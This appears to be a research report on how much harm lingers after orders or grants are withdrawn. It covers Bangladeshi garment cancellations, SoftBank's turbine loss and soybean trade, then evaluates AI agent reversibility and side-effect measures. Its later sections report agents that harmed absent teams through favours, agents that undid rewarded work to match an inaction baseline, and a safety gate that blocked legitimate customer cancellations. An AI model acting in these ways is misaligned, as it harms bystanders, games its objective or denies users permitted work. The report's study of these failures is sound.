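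The survey could overstate the harm if researchers who had lost money were more eager to answer, or understate it if those who had left research never saw it. It has no comparison group of similar researchers with uninterrupted grants, so it cannot show how many projects would have stalled anyway. A study can also permanently lose data even if all its funding is restored. If researchers measure the same patients every three months and miss two rounds, later funding can pay for new measurements but cannot recover the missing ones.

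### When the staff have gone

Many cancelled grants paid people's wages, and economists know much more about the effects of losing a job than about the effects of interrupting a project. The classic study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), used Pennsylvania administrative records from 1974 to 1986 to follow workers who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left during a large contraction. Five years after leaving, these workers were still earning about 25% less than expected, judging by similar workers who kept their jobs. The losses were large even for people who found work at a similar firm.

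Those workers had been with their employers for years and lost their jobs during a deep industrial slump. A research assistant on a two-year contract has less to lose and would probably have changed jobs soon anyway. The comparison with people who kept their jobs throughout probably also overstates the loss somewhat, since a few of the displaced workers would have left for other reasons. But the study explains why a new job may not make up for an old one, which matters if funding is reinstated after the staff have moved on.

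Workers may fare better if their old employer takes them back. In *Recall and Unemployment*, Fujita and Moscarini (2017) used a large US household survey covering 1990 to 2013. They found that over 40% of workers who left a job and became unemployed returned to the same employer, including some who had not expected to. These workers spent less time unemployed than those who changed employers, and their wages held up better. Returning may not fully explain the difference, though, because employers choose whom to recall and people with good offers elsewhere do not wait.

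The length of the interruption also matters. Fujita and Moscarini found that the longer workers were unemployed, the less likely their old employer was to rehire them, and that this explained most of the fall in their overall chances of finding work. A three-month interruption, as in California, would leave a fair chance of getting the same team back. After more than a year, a reinstated NEH project is more likely to need new people, and its three-month restart period would then have to cover recruiting and training them. This is an inference from ordinary layoffs, because neither study looks at jobs that ended with a grant and became possible again when a court restored it.

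Where people live also affects how much they lose. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau and colleagues, 2023) applied one method to employment records from seven European countries. Workers who lost their jobs in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much in earnings as those in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because they were less likely to find another job. If a funder cancelled the same grant in Lisbon and Copenhagen and restored both on the same day, the remaining losses could be much larger in Lisbon.

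## What happened to suppliers and competitors when large orders were withdrawn?

The effects of withdrawing a commercial order vary widely because the supplier may be able to sell the same goods to someone else, whereas a researcher who loses a grant can seldom find another funder in time. In March 2020 clothing brands cancelled orders that factories in Bangladesh were already sewing, and many refused to pay even for the cloth, so most of the loss fell on the suppliers. In November 2026 the Japanese investment group SoftBank reported a $3.7 billion loss after it changed its plans for power equipment it had reserved. Much of the loss in that case fell on the buyer, and GE Vernova, which is supplying turbines for SoftBank's largest project, reported no effect on its business.

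### Clothing orders in Bangladesh

A garment factory usually buys fabric and pays its workers before the brand pays anything. If the brand cancels halfway through, it may have spent very little, while the factory is left with cloth cut to that brand's designs for one season. Kurtenbach (2020), reporting for the Associated Press, quotes a supplier who had already imported his fabric and wondered how his company would survive.

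*Abandoned?* (Anner, 2020) reports an online survey of Bangladeshi suppliers conducted between 21 and 25 March 2020, as the cancellations were arriving. Of the country's roughly 2,000 suppliers, 316 completed it. When buyers cancelled orders, 72.1% of them refused to pay for materials suppliers had already bought, and 91.3% refused to pay for cutting and sewing. About 53% of suppliers had shut down most of their operations, and another 4.5% had closed completely. Almost none had received help from buyers to pay workers they sent home or severance to those they dismissed.

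Anner's summary overstates some of these results. He writes that more than half of suppliers lost "the bulk" of their finished or nearly finished orders, but that count includes suppliers that lost 26% to 50%. Only about 28% lost more than half. He also writes that 72.4% of furloughed workers went home without pay, but 72.4% is the share of suppliers that said they could not pay such workers. If those suppliers were smaller than average, the share of workers sent home without pay was lower.

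The suppliers who had suffered most may have been the most eager to answer the survey, and all of the suppliers had an interest in pressuring buyers. Late deliveries of Chinese fabric, which 93% of suppliers reported, could explain some of the shutdowns, but Bangladesh's own lockdown could not, because the government announced it on the survey's last day.

Public pressure then led many brands to reverse their cancellations. Anner reports that by 1 April, H&M, Inditex, Target and three other large buyers had committed to pay for all orders that were finished or in production. Ten others, including Primark and Walmart, had not. Primark agreed later that month to pay for about £370 million of goods. The garment exporters' association in Bangladesh had counted about $3.2 billion in cancelled or suspended orders, and it later reported that buyers had reinstated most of them, often at a discount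 or with delayed payment.

These terms made a reinstated order worth less than the original, and new orders came on worse terms too. In a later survey of 75 suppliers in 15 countries, Anner found that buyers were paying an average of 77 days after shipment, compared with 43 days before the pandemic. A factory that ships $1 million of clothes a month would therefore be owed about $1.1 million more at any given time. Buyers were also paying prices about 12% lower than a year earlier.

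Most of this evidence comes from suppliers. Penn State's *CGWR and WRC Collaborate on New Research Brief Focused on Garment Workers* introduces a follow-up in which Anner, Scott Nova and Liana Foxvog used trade data instead. They found a massive fall in clothing imports and attributed it to the cancellations. The data confirm that the shock was large, but imports would also have fallen if brands had honoured every existing order and placed fewer new ones.

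Bangladesh's garment industry as a whole recovered quickly. Its exports fell from about $34 billion in the year to June 2019 to $28 billion a year later, then reached $43 billion in the year to June 2022. Workers did not necessarily share in the recovery. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen surveyed 1,000 factories about March 2020 to December 2021 and found that, after reopening, they employed only about 75% as many people as before the pandemic. Some of the workers who lost those jobs may have found work at factories outside the survey.

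How much of this harm was a residual effect of the orders depends on what the outcome is compared with. If the brands had never placed the spring orders, the factories would have had no unpaid fabric bills, but they would have had even less work, and many of the same people would have lost their jobs. The unpaid bills are therefore the clearest residual effect of ordering and then cancelling. For a brand that later reinstated its order, the right comparison is with an order that was never interrupted. By that comparison, a worker who went unpaid in April and lost her job suffered a loss that the brand's payment in June may not repair.

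### SoftBank's gas turbines

SoftBank wanted the equipment for AI data centres, mainly for a site in Ohio that is planned to have 9.2 gigawatts (GW) of gas-fired generation. Buyers wait years for turbines, and SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, explained that the company had hurried to secure equipment in advance, according to Business Standard's *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*. Jolyen's *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders* reports that SoftBank reserved over 13 GW, nearly 50% more than it needed, and paid about $9.5 billion in advance.

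SoftBank's earnings report of 10 November divided its ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion) loss into ¥457.0 billion of non-refundable advances and ¥140.2 billion for changing and settling contracts, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). SoftBank may also get rebates of up to $2.1 billion on equipment it buys over the next ten years. It did not record them as an asset, according to Freedom Bunker's *Masa’s $3.7 Billion Bonfire* (2026). If it received them all, its loss would shrink to about $1.6 billion.

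It is less clear how much equipment SoftBank gave up. The Tom's Hardware headline *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* implies that SoftBank cancelled all 13 GW. But in December GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, described a contract with SoftBank for slightly under 8 GW at the Ohio site. Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards* reports that GE Vernova had already collected more than half of the contract's value and expects deliveries to pick up in 2028 and 2029. If both figures are right, SoftBank gave up at most about 5 GW, probably from other manufacturers. Goto would not name the suppliers involved.

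Those suppliers may have lost nothing. They keep the advances, will receive the settlements, and can try to sell the same factory time again. UBS specialist Allyson Gordon made this argument about GE Vernova in a note quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Could Be First Shoe To Drop* (2026). The company had 122 GW of orders and reservations and was booking projects through 2031, so it could absorb some cancellations. Other customers would probably take any turbines that became available, perhaps at higher prices. J.P. Morgan analysts also thought GE Vernova could very probably give delayed slots to other customers, according to Boursorama's *Le cours de l'action GE Vernova recule après la révision par SoftBank*.

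Later figures support them. GE Vernova's shares fell by more than 6% on the day of SoftBank's report, but in December the company raised its forecast for fourth-quarter gas contracts from at least 13 GW to 15 to 20 GW. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports that new contracts cost 10% to 20% more than at the end of 2025 and that the company was already selling slots for 2032. In such a market, a manufacturer could be better off reselling a cancelled slot than if SoftBank had kept it.

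The long queue protects the manufacturers, but it also means that SoftBank's extra reservations probably delayed other buyers. In July 2026 GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). SoftBank's surplus was a little over 4 GW, which would occupy GE Vernova's factories for less than two months at the 30 GW a year the company plans to be able to make by 2030. The delay would be longer at today's lower output, but shorter at each manufacturer if SoftBank had spread its reservations among several.

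That is an average, and some buyers may have lost much more. If a manufacturer offers a cancelled 2028 slot to a new customer, that customer might get its turbines three years sooner without shortening anyone else's wait. A buyer that had already redesigned its project around batteries or converted jet engines instead of turbines would probably not switch back. No one has identified a buyer that SoftBank delayed, and demand from other AI companies would have produced a queue anyway. The Business Times' *AI’s hunger for turbines is sucking in entire industries* describes late container ships and costlier gas pipelines, but attributes them to AI's demand for power in general.

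### OpenAI's memory-chip letters

A plan to buy can affect a market before anyone places an order. On 1 October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean firms that make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. A letter of intent normally doesn't oblige anyone to buy. These letters covered up to 900,000 wafers a month, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. Press estimates put that at about 40% of world DRAM output.

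Other buyers rushed to secure supplies that autumn. Reuters reported that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had told the American manufacturer Micron in October that they would take as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price. The computer maker Lenovo built up unusually large stocks of components. Between September and November, Samsung raised some of its memory prices by as much as 60%. On 3 December, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer memory brand, and stop shipping Crucial products by the end of February 2026.

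The evidence that the letters caused all of this is weak. Memory prices were already rising in September. Micron said it was closing Crucial because demand from AI data centres had surged and it wanted to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. It did not mention OpenAI. The 900,000 wafers were also a target for later years, so OpenAI was not taking them off the market in the autumn of 2025.

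The letters could still have affected what other buyers expected. A purchasing manager who read that two manufacturers might devote so much of their output to one customer had a good reason to order early, even if OpenAI never bought a wafer. The rush in October fits this explanation. But memory companies renegotiate many of their prices every quarter, and a new quarter began on the day of the announcement, so even a sharp price change that week would not isolate the letters' effect. The letters probably added to a shortage that was coming anyway, but nobody has shown by how much.

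If OpenAI let the letters lapse, it would probably lose little money itself. Manufacturers could move production back to memory for ordinary computers within months, since much of the equipment is the same. Micron's Crucial brand would be harder to restore, because Micron would have to win back shops, rebuild a sales team and persuade customers who had since bought other brands. If Micron dropped Crucial because of AI demand in general, rather than OpenAI's letters, it would have no reason to try. People who paid high prices for memory in the meantime would not get their money back.

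### Soybeans from the United States and Brazil

China buys more soybeans than any other country, and its government can redirect purchases through tariffs and state-owned trading companies. In July 2018 it answered new American tariffs with a 25% duty on US soybeans, and importers turned to Brazil. A trade deal in January 2020 brought them back. In 2025 another round of tariffs stopped the trade again, and in September China imported no US soybeans at all. Chinese customs data give these shares of the country's soybean imports:

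| Year | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, before the first dispute | 34% | 53% |
| 2018 | 19% | 75% |
| 2021, after the first deal | 33% | 60% |
| 2024, before the second dispute | 21% | 71% |
| 2025 | 15% | 74% |

US soybean sales to China almost fully recovered the first time. China bought about 33 million tonnes from the United States in 2017, 17 million in 2018 and 32 million in 2021. African swine fever contributed to these changes, along with the tariffs and the deal. It killed much of China's pig herd in 2018 and 2019, which reduced the need for soybean feed, and farmers then rebuilt their herds. But the disease would have cut purchases from every country, so it cannot explain why the US share halved and then recovered.

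Farmers can return to old customers more easily than many manufacturers can. Soybeans from different countries are nearly interchangeable, farmers can store them for months, and American farmers can switch between maize and soybeans from one year to the next. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture still estimated that retaliatory tariffs, mostly China's, reduced American agricultural exports by about $27 billion from mid-2018 to the end of 2019, with soybeans accounting for some 70% of the loss. The government paid farmers about $23 billion in compensation, so taxpayers bore much of the cost, and they did not get that money back when orders recovered in 2020 and 2021.

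The US share then fell from 33% to 21% by 2024, before the second dispute began. This could be a delayed effect of the first dispute, if it encouraged Brazilians to invest in land and ports that later made their soybeans cheaper. Brazil's crop agency, Conab, reports that farmers planted about 35 million hectares of soybeans in the 2017–18 season and 47 million in 2024–25, an increase of about 1.7 million hectares a year. But they had already been adding about 1.4 million a year in the previous decade. If that pace would have continued without the dispute, the dispute could account for only about a fifth of the expansion.

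Some of the investment will probably last no matter how much China buys from the United States. Cofco, a Chinese state-owned food company, has been building a large export terminal at the Brazilian port of Santos. Once Cofco has paid for the terminal, it has good reason to keep using it, like the foreign firms in the sunk-cost model.

According to the White House, China agreed in late 2025 to buy 12 million tonnes of US soybeans by the end of the year and at least 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that China had bought the first 12 million. At China's 2025 level of imports, 25 million tonnes would be about 22% of the total. So even if China keeps its promise, US farmers would return roughly to their 2024 position, well below that of 2017.

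The new purchases also depend more on politics than on price. State-owned companies made most of them when US soybeans cost more than Brazilian ones and still faced a 13% duty, so private Chinese processors had little reason to buy. Sellers who know this may hesitate to invest in supplying China again, even when they have plenty of orders.

### When the effects are large

| Case | Allocator's own loss | What others had done by then | What returned |
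|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Little, if the brand refused to pay | Bought fabric and paid workers | Most orders, often on worse terms, and total exports |
| Turbines | $3.7 billion before rebates | Set aside factory slots; other buyers may have waited or changed plans | Probably the slots, for other customers |
| Memory chips | Probably little if the letters lapse | Ordered early; Micron closed a brand, mainly because of wider AI demand | Production could shift back; the brand might not |
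| Soybeans | Higher prices for other soybeans | Brazil added farmland and ports, mostly on an existing trend | Nearly all US sales by 2021; so far only part after 2025 |

The allocator's loss is a poor guide to everyone else's. On a measure that counts only the allocator's own losses, SoftBank's withdrawal would rank as by far the harder to reverse of the equipment and clothing cases, although its suppliers probably benefited. A brand that cancelled its shirt orders and paid nothing would appear to have lost almost nothing. This is partly because a forfeited deposit is a loss to the allocator but compensates the supplier.

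Suppliers lost least when another customer wanted what the first had given up. A turbine slot for 2028 is still only a place in a factory's schedule, and many companies want it. A half-sewn shirt with a brand's label on it is useful to hardly anyone else, and in March 2020 the other brands were cancelling too. Resale therefore depends on the state of the market as well as the product. If AI investment fell sharply and many developers gave up turbines at once, the manufacturers would find it much harder to resell their slots, although the deposits would still protect them.

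Time mattered mainly because it let others spend money or make commitments. Bangladeshi factories suffered badly from cancellations that came only weeks or months after the orders, because they had already bought the fabric. American farmers lost their largest customer for well over a year but regained most of their sales, because their land and machinery remained useful for other crops. Lost jobs, a closed brand and a new port were harder to reverse, though the evidence that the withdrawn orders caused them is much better for some of the jobs than for the brand or the port.

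These are only four cases, all prominent, and they differ in too many ways to show how much each feature matters. They also provide more evidence about suppliers than about competitors. A supplier knows which order it lost and can report it in a survey, but a developer that abandoned a power station in 2025 because the wait for a turbine was too long may never learn that SoftBank had reserved more than it needed.

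## What do existing measures of reversibility for AI systems count?

Few AI agent designs include a way to undo the agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It adds that payments, messages and other outside commitments often cannot literally be undone, because the agent does not own what it has changed.

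Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how reversible an agent's actions are. The $10 million component order is a useful test of these measures because the buyer got everything back when it cancelled on day 80, but the supplier had lost $3 million on a machine and a competitor had closed a production line.

### The share of tools an agent can undo

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working. They sort an agent's actions into four classes. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, changes nothing in the outside world. A reversible action, such as creating a file, has an exact inverse, in this case deleting it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further step can leave the world in an acceptable state, as when an agent cancels a booking for a fee. An irreversible action, such as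 a settled payment, has no compensation or only a prohibitively expensive one.

The reversibility ratio of a task is then

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task.

Suppose the purchasing system has five tools: search for suppliers, compare quotes, draft an order, place an order and cancel an order. Searching and comparing are idempotent, and drafting is reversible. If free cancellation is the exact inverse of ordering, and ordering again is the exact inverse of cancelling, all five tools count and the ratio is 1. If cancellation only compensates for the order, the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. The paper's examples do not show which label applies, because they class cancellation with a fee as compensable and this order can be cancelled for free. The supplier's machine and the competitor's line affect the ratio only if whoever assigns the labels considers them.

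The definition of "compensable" gives that person no reason to do so, because it only requires the final state to be acceptable under the user's new instructions. In one of the paper's test tasks, the user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after an agent had planned the event. The tools were simulated, so no real caterer had bought food for the dinner.

Zhai and colleagues measure the cost of such a change as the cost of the compensating steps plus the work the agent throws away. Their method went back only as far as the earliest step that conflicted with the new instructions. It discarded an average of 0.78 steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17. The user benefits from these savings, but the formula doesn't count effects on the caterer.

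The ratio also does not account for how large an order is or how often the agent uses each tool. Zhai and colleagues conclude that in a run of n actions, at least (1 − ρ)n actions on average will have unavoidable costs if the user changes course. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, but a purchasing system may search a hundred times and order once. Adding ten read-only tools would raise the ratio from 0.6 to 0.87 without changing the effect on the supplier.

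### Whether an outsider has acted

Waghmare and Sufi propose a five-step scale, Reversibility Classes, that does take outsiders into account. An R0 action has no effect, and an R1 action can be undone exactly. After an R2 action, a known further step can bring about an acceptable equivalent of the earlier state with limited effort. Recovering from an R3 action takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, and an R4 action is irreversible.

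Exact restoration requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent or its user already has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. The buyer has its records and a right to cancel, but the supplier has received the order and bought a machine because of it, so the order cannot be R1.

It is harder to say whether the order belongs in R2 or R4. It fits R2 if the buyer accepts a returned deposit as equivalent to never having ordered, because the agent's own side decides what difference is acceptable. The suggested policy for R2 is to ask a person or use a pre-approved budget, and any budget would cover this order because cancelling it costs nothing. However, the scale puts the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. An order is a message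 meant for the supplier, so it would also fit R4, where the suggested policy never lets an agent act on its own.

Another convention ignores incidental notifications, so if changing a record happens to notify someone, the class depends on whether the agent can restore the record. This is practical because much office software notifies someone whenever anything changes. But it makes the class of an order depend on how the agent sends it. An emailed order is a delivery to an outsider and belongs in R4. If the agent instead changes a record from "draft" to "ordered" and the software notifies the supplier, a reviewer might treat that notice as incidental, even though the supplier would buy the same machine in both cases. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

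Their own review suggests that the classes are hard to apply. After they published draft classes for 536 tools, Sufi reviewed 150 of them, rating 148 and leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher (less reversible) for 67 and lower for six. The check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, he approved in batches ratings that an AI system had proposed. The 51% match rate is also not an estimate of the registry's accuracy, partly because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, although these are a small minority of the registry.

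Even so, the changes were concentrated among the 31 tools that the draft listed as exactly restorable. Only one kept that class, while 15 moved to R2 and 15 to R3 or R4. The draft and the review differed partly because they were based on different assumptions about which outsiders might see a change. The requirement that makes the scale sensitive to other people is probably also one of the hardest to judge.

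The order would get the same class as a $100 order of the same kind. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has a similar limitation. It grades twelve kinds of action, and it rates contacting a third party "hard to reverse" no matter what the third party then does.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, produce a score between 0 and 1 instead of a class. A person labels each tool by hand, and the software looks for a series of steps that would undo a proposed action. The weakest step sets the score. A step that compensates for an action scores

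w × (1 − loss),

where w is the labeller's confidence and "loss" stands for whatever the step fails to recover, such as a fee. An action with an external side effect scores 0. In the main tests, the software blocked any change that scored below 0.80.

If the labeller is 95% confident that the buyer can cancel the component order without loss, the order scores 0.95 and goes ahead. If the labeller marks it as an external side effect, it scores 0 and the software blocks it. POLAR can therefore account for the supplier only by blocking the order.

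In tests in a simulated shop, the label for external side effects stopped customer-service agents from accepting returns and cancelling pending orders, which customers may legitimately want. One model's average score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. On airline tasks, four of the six models improved. But a version that blocked nearly every change to a booking did about as well as the full system when Kang and colleagues tried it on one model, so the improvement may have come from general caution.

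Blocking cancellations could also leave a supplier worse off. A mistaken order does the least damage if the buyer cancels it early, and a gate that treats the cancellation as the risky action would delay that cancellation.

### Work that other people have done since

In several of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, undoing an agent's work also undid someone else's. In their database test, it deleted another user's row. In another test, they saved a copy of a text file, let an agent edit it, and then added a change by another writer. Restoring the saved copy erased that writer's change in all eight cases.

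A more careful method compared the versions to remove only the agent's edit. It worked in all four cases where the other writer had changed a different paragraph. In the four cases where both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged. In Git, which programmers use to track changes, the documented undo command removed a colleague's later change from the branch and left the agent's mistaken change in place.

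These were small tests on invented files, so they show that a restoration can destroy later work but not how often it does. They also help explain why the component order is a difficult case. Merging worked when the two edits were independent, but the supplier bought its machine because of the order, so the case is closer to two edits on the same line. No procedure can withdraw the order and leave the investment as valuable as it was, so someone has to decide whose loss matters more.

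*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that lets the user list facts an agent must not change. TaskVM checks new screenshots to see whether the agent has done its task and whether the listed facts are unchanged. If a colleague edits something in the meantime, TaskVM flags a conflict instead of silently overwriting the edit. An agent using TaskVM passed 21 of 36 test tasks, while an agent using the same model without it passed 18 and took about half as long. The purchasing system's user could protect a supplier this way only if the supplier's position appeared on a screen the agent can see, and a machine on the supplier's factory floor normally would not appear there.

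Yang and colleagues count a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a stricter standard, in which developers describe an undo by its consequences as well as its command. It notes that cancelling an agent's action does not remove data the action has already copied. By this standard, "order cancelled, deposit returned" would be an incomplete description of day 80.

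### Learning from experience whether an agent can return

Some researchers avoid hand-written labels by having agents learn which actions they can undo. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes a method in which a neural network receives pairs of events in random order and predicts which came first. A glass is always on the table before it lies broken on the floor, so the network can predict the order with near certainty, and the method treats the change as irreversible. A bouncing ball goes down and comes up again, so the network can do no better than 50%, and the method treats the change as reversible.

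The agent can then avoid irreversible actions or receive a penalty for taking them. The penalty is more flexible because it still allows these actions when they are needed. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, roughly half the levels require at least one irreversible move, and an agent with the penalty still solved nearly all of them.

A more recent method, from Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimates the chance Φ that the agent will return to its earlier state within K steps of an action. After each attempt it updates the estimate:

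Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy,

where y is 1 if the agent returned in time and 0 if it did not, and α is a small number that sets how quickly the estimate changes. In a simple simulated walk along a cliff, the full method reduced falls by more than 99.8%. Most of the benefit came from an extra rule that puts the agent back where it was after a bad step. A simulator allows that, but no one can put a supplier back to day 0.

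If the purchasing system records only its own deposits and open orders, and repeatedly places an order and cancels it after 80 days, it returns to the same recorded state each time. Φ approaches 1 with a limit of 90 days and 0 with a limit of 60 days. The supplier's losses affect neither result. The method based on the order of events would also classify the order as reversible, because "order open" and "no order open" alternate.

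A system that could observe the supplier's capacity might do better, because it would detect that the supplier tends to add machines after large orders and keep them. But if the record includes every price and stock level in the market, the same state never recurs, and even doing nothing appears irreversible, so somebody still has to decide which changes matter. The system would also have to learn by placing orders, and suppliers would bear the expense.

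### Options lost compared with doing nothing

Penalties for side effects go further, because they compare the agent's state with what would have happened otherwise. The measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* starts from R(x; y), which in its simplest form is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from state x to state y. Let s be the current state and s′ the baseline, meaning the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Relative reachability is the average loss across all the states in the set S:

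d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over every state y in S.

The relative reachability penalty rises with the number of states the agent can no longer reach. An older penalty depended only on whether the agent could still reach the baseline, so breaking one vase incurred the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

The penalty for the component order depends on what the description of a state includes. If it includes only whether an order is open, there are two states. The purchasing system can reach both after cancelling, just as it could have without ordering, so the penalty is 0. If the description also includes whether the supplier still has its $3 million, there are four states. The system could have reached all four if it had never ordered, but after cancelling it cannot reach the two in which the supplier has its money, so the penalty is (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5.

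Including the supplier does not fully solve the problem, because R measures what the buyer's system can do. If the system could send the supplier $3 million, it could still reach all four states, and the penalty would be 0 even if it never sent the money. A loss of only $30 would also give a penalty of 0.5, because the description records only whether there was a loss. The paper suggests giving more weight to states that people value more.

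Attainable utility, a related measure, replaces the states with a set of goals, G. It asks how well the agent could achieve each goal g from the current state, V(s), and from the baseline, V(s′), and averages the differences:

d(s; s′) = (1/|G|) × Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|, summed over every goal g in G.

If all the goals concern the buyer's money and stock, the cancelled order scores 0. If one goal is to maximise the buyer's cash and another is to maximise the supplier's, the differences are $0 and $3 million, which average $1.5 million. This measure responds to the size of the loss, but its standard form also penalises gains. For example, it penalises the extra profit of the firm that served another buyer after the supplier turned that buyer away. A variant counts only reductions.

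The inaction baseline gives both measures an advantage over labels, because a line that would have closed anyway adds nothing to the penalty. But the baseline can also lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would otherwise have destroyed it. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase was broken in the baseline.

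Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. In the paper's example, an agent is driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A milder version of the problem arises when a buyer orders from the same supplier every quarter. A quarter without an order would already hurt the supplier, so comparing a cancelled order with no order at all leaves out some of what the supplier lost relative to normal business.

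Both measures are far from practical use in a market. The experiments used tiny simulated worlds and a perfect model of what would have happened without the agent. The exact version of relative reachability also compares every pair of states, and a market described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states and a trillion pairs.

### Losses to other people

In 2020 a survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), observed that researchers had studied how a single agent affects its environment but not how its side effects change the behaviour and rewards of other agents. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make a similar complaint about relative reachability and attainable utility, which they say consider only the agent's own future abilities. They add other people's prospects to the agent's reward. Leaving out a discount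 for time, the version meant to prevent harm gives the agent a final reward of

α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × Σ P(V) × min(V(end), V(start)).

Each V is a possible account of how well someone can expect to do from a given state, and P(V) is the probability the agent assigns to it. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. Because of the minimum, the agent gets no extra reward for making others better off than they were at the start. If each V belongs to a different firm, one firm's gain therefore can't offset another firm's loss.

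If the purchasing system gives equal weight to the supplier, which loses $3 million, and the competitor, whose closed line was worth $2 million, the order reduces the system's reward by α₂ × $2.5 million. This measure includes both the machine and the line, whether or not the buyer can cancel for free. But if α₂ is 0.1, the system would still place the order when its own expected benefit was more than $250,000.

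Alamdari and colleagues chose the starting state as the baseline for simplicity. With this baseline, the method counts the competitor's line as a loss even if the line would have closed anyway, and it misses the forgone profit on the order that the supplier turned away. The method also assumes that the other parties follow fixed rules, such as a supplier always buying a machine when a large order arrives. This assumption fails for a supplier that learns from a cancellation to distrust the next order.

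In one of their examples, an agent in a workshop carries a tool for its whole shift, long after it has finished with it, and others can't do their work. A buyer that holds factory time it will later cancel does much the same to its competitors. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives an office example, in which a manager's AI assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organise their work. The paper introduces simulated worlds for testing whether an assistant reduces bystanders' ability to reach their goals. The assistant often does not know what those goals are.

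Experiments with language models have begun to count harm to people who are not present. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), software agents could do favours for others, and some of the favours damaged the work of an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty for causing harm cut the harmful share from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours overall (70.5% instead of 77.5%), so they became safer partly by helping less. Feedback that identified which piece of code had broken another team's tests seemed to let agents keep helping in safer ways. Programmers can get such feedback automatically, but a buyer has no comparable test for whether a supplier has lost money.

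If several agents cause a loss together, someone has to divide it among them. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, propose a formula for robots that are harmless alone but get in people's way together. Let H be the joint harm, H_max the worst possible harm, and H_i the lowest harm that agent i could have achieved by changing only what it controls. Apart from a tiny constant, agent i's blame is

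H × b_i ÷ (the sum of b for all agents), where b_i = ½ × (H_max + H − H_i).

Suppose two AI purchasing systems, A and B, both cancel orders with one supplier and cause a $6 million loss, the worst possible. If A had kept its order, the loss would have been $2 million. B's order was too small to change the loss. Then b is 5 for A and 3 for B, so A gets $3.75 million of the blame and B gets $2.25 million. That seems too much for B, which could not have reduced the loss. The formula gives every agent some blame because it rescales the values to keep them from going below zero.

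Rustagi and Saisubramanian also assume that the robots cooperate and that a central monitor already knows the total harm. Their method could help divide the supplier's loss among competing buyers, but someone would first have to find out how large the loss was.

None of these calculations includes what the competitor came to believe, for example that the manufacturer was expanding. *Epistemic side effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) treats effects on beliefs as a separate safety problem. A measure could in principle add each party's beliefs to its description of a state, but the purchasing system would then need a model of what its competitors infer from its orders.

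| Measure | What it counts | What it misses in the component order | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility ratio | Share of tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse | The machine, the closed line and the order's size | Someone has labelled cancellation correctly |
| Reversibility Classes | Whether anyone outside has seen or acted on a change, and how hard recovery is | The size of others' losses; the losses altogether if the order is R2 | A clear line between intended and incidental messages |
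| POLAR score | The weakest step in undoing an action; external effects score 0 | The size of others' losses | Complete and accurate labels |
| Learned chance of return | How often the agent gets back to a recorded state in time | Anything the agent does not observe | Many earlier orders to learn from |
| Relative reachability | States the agent can no longer reach, compared with doing nothing | The machine and the line, unless the description includes them | A model of the market without the order |
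| Attainable utility | Changes in how well the agent could achieve chosen goals | Anyone whose interests are not among the goals | A model of the market without the order |
| Reward that includes others | Others' expected losses since the start | The supplier's refused customer; it also counts a line that would have closed anyway | Knowledge of others' interests, and fixed behaviour |
| Blame assignment | Each agent's share of a joint harm | Any loss the monitor does not know about | Cooperative agents and a known total |

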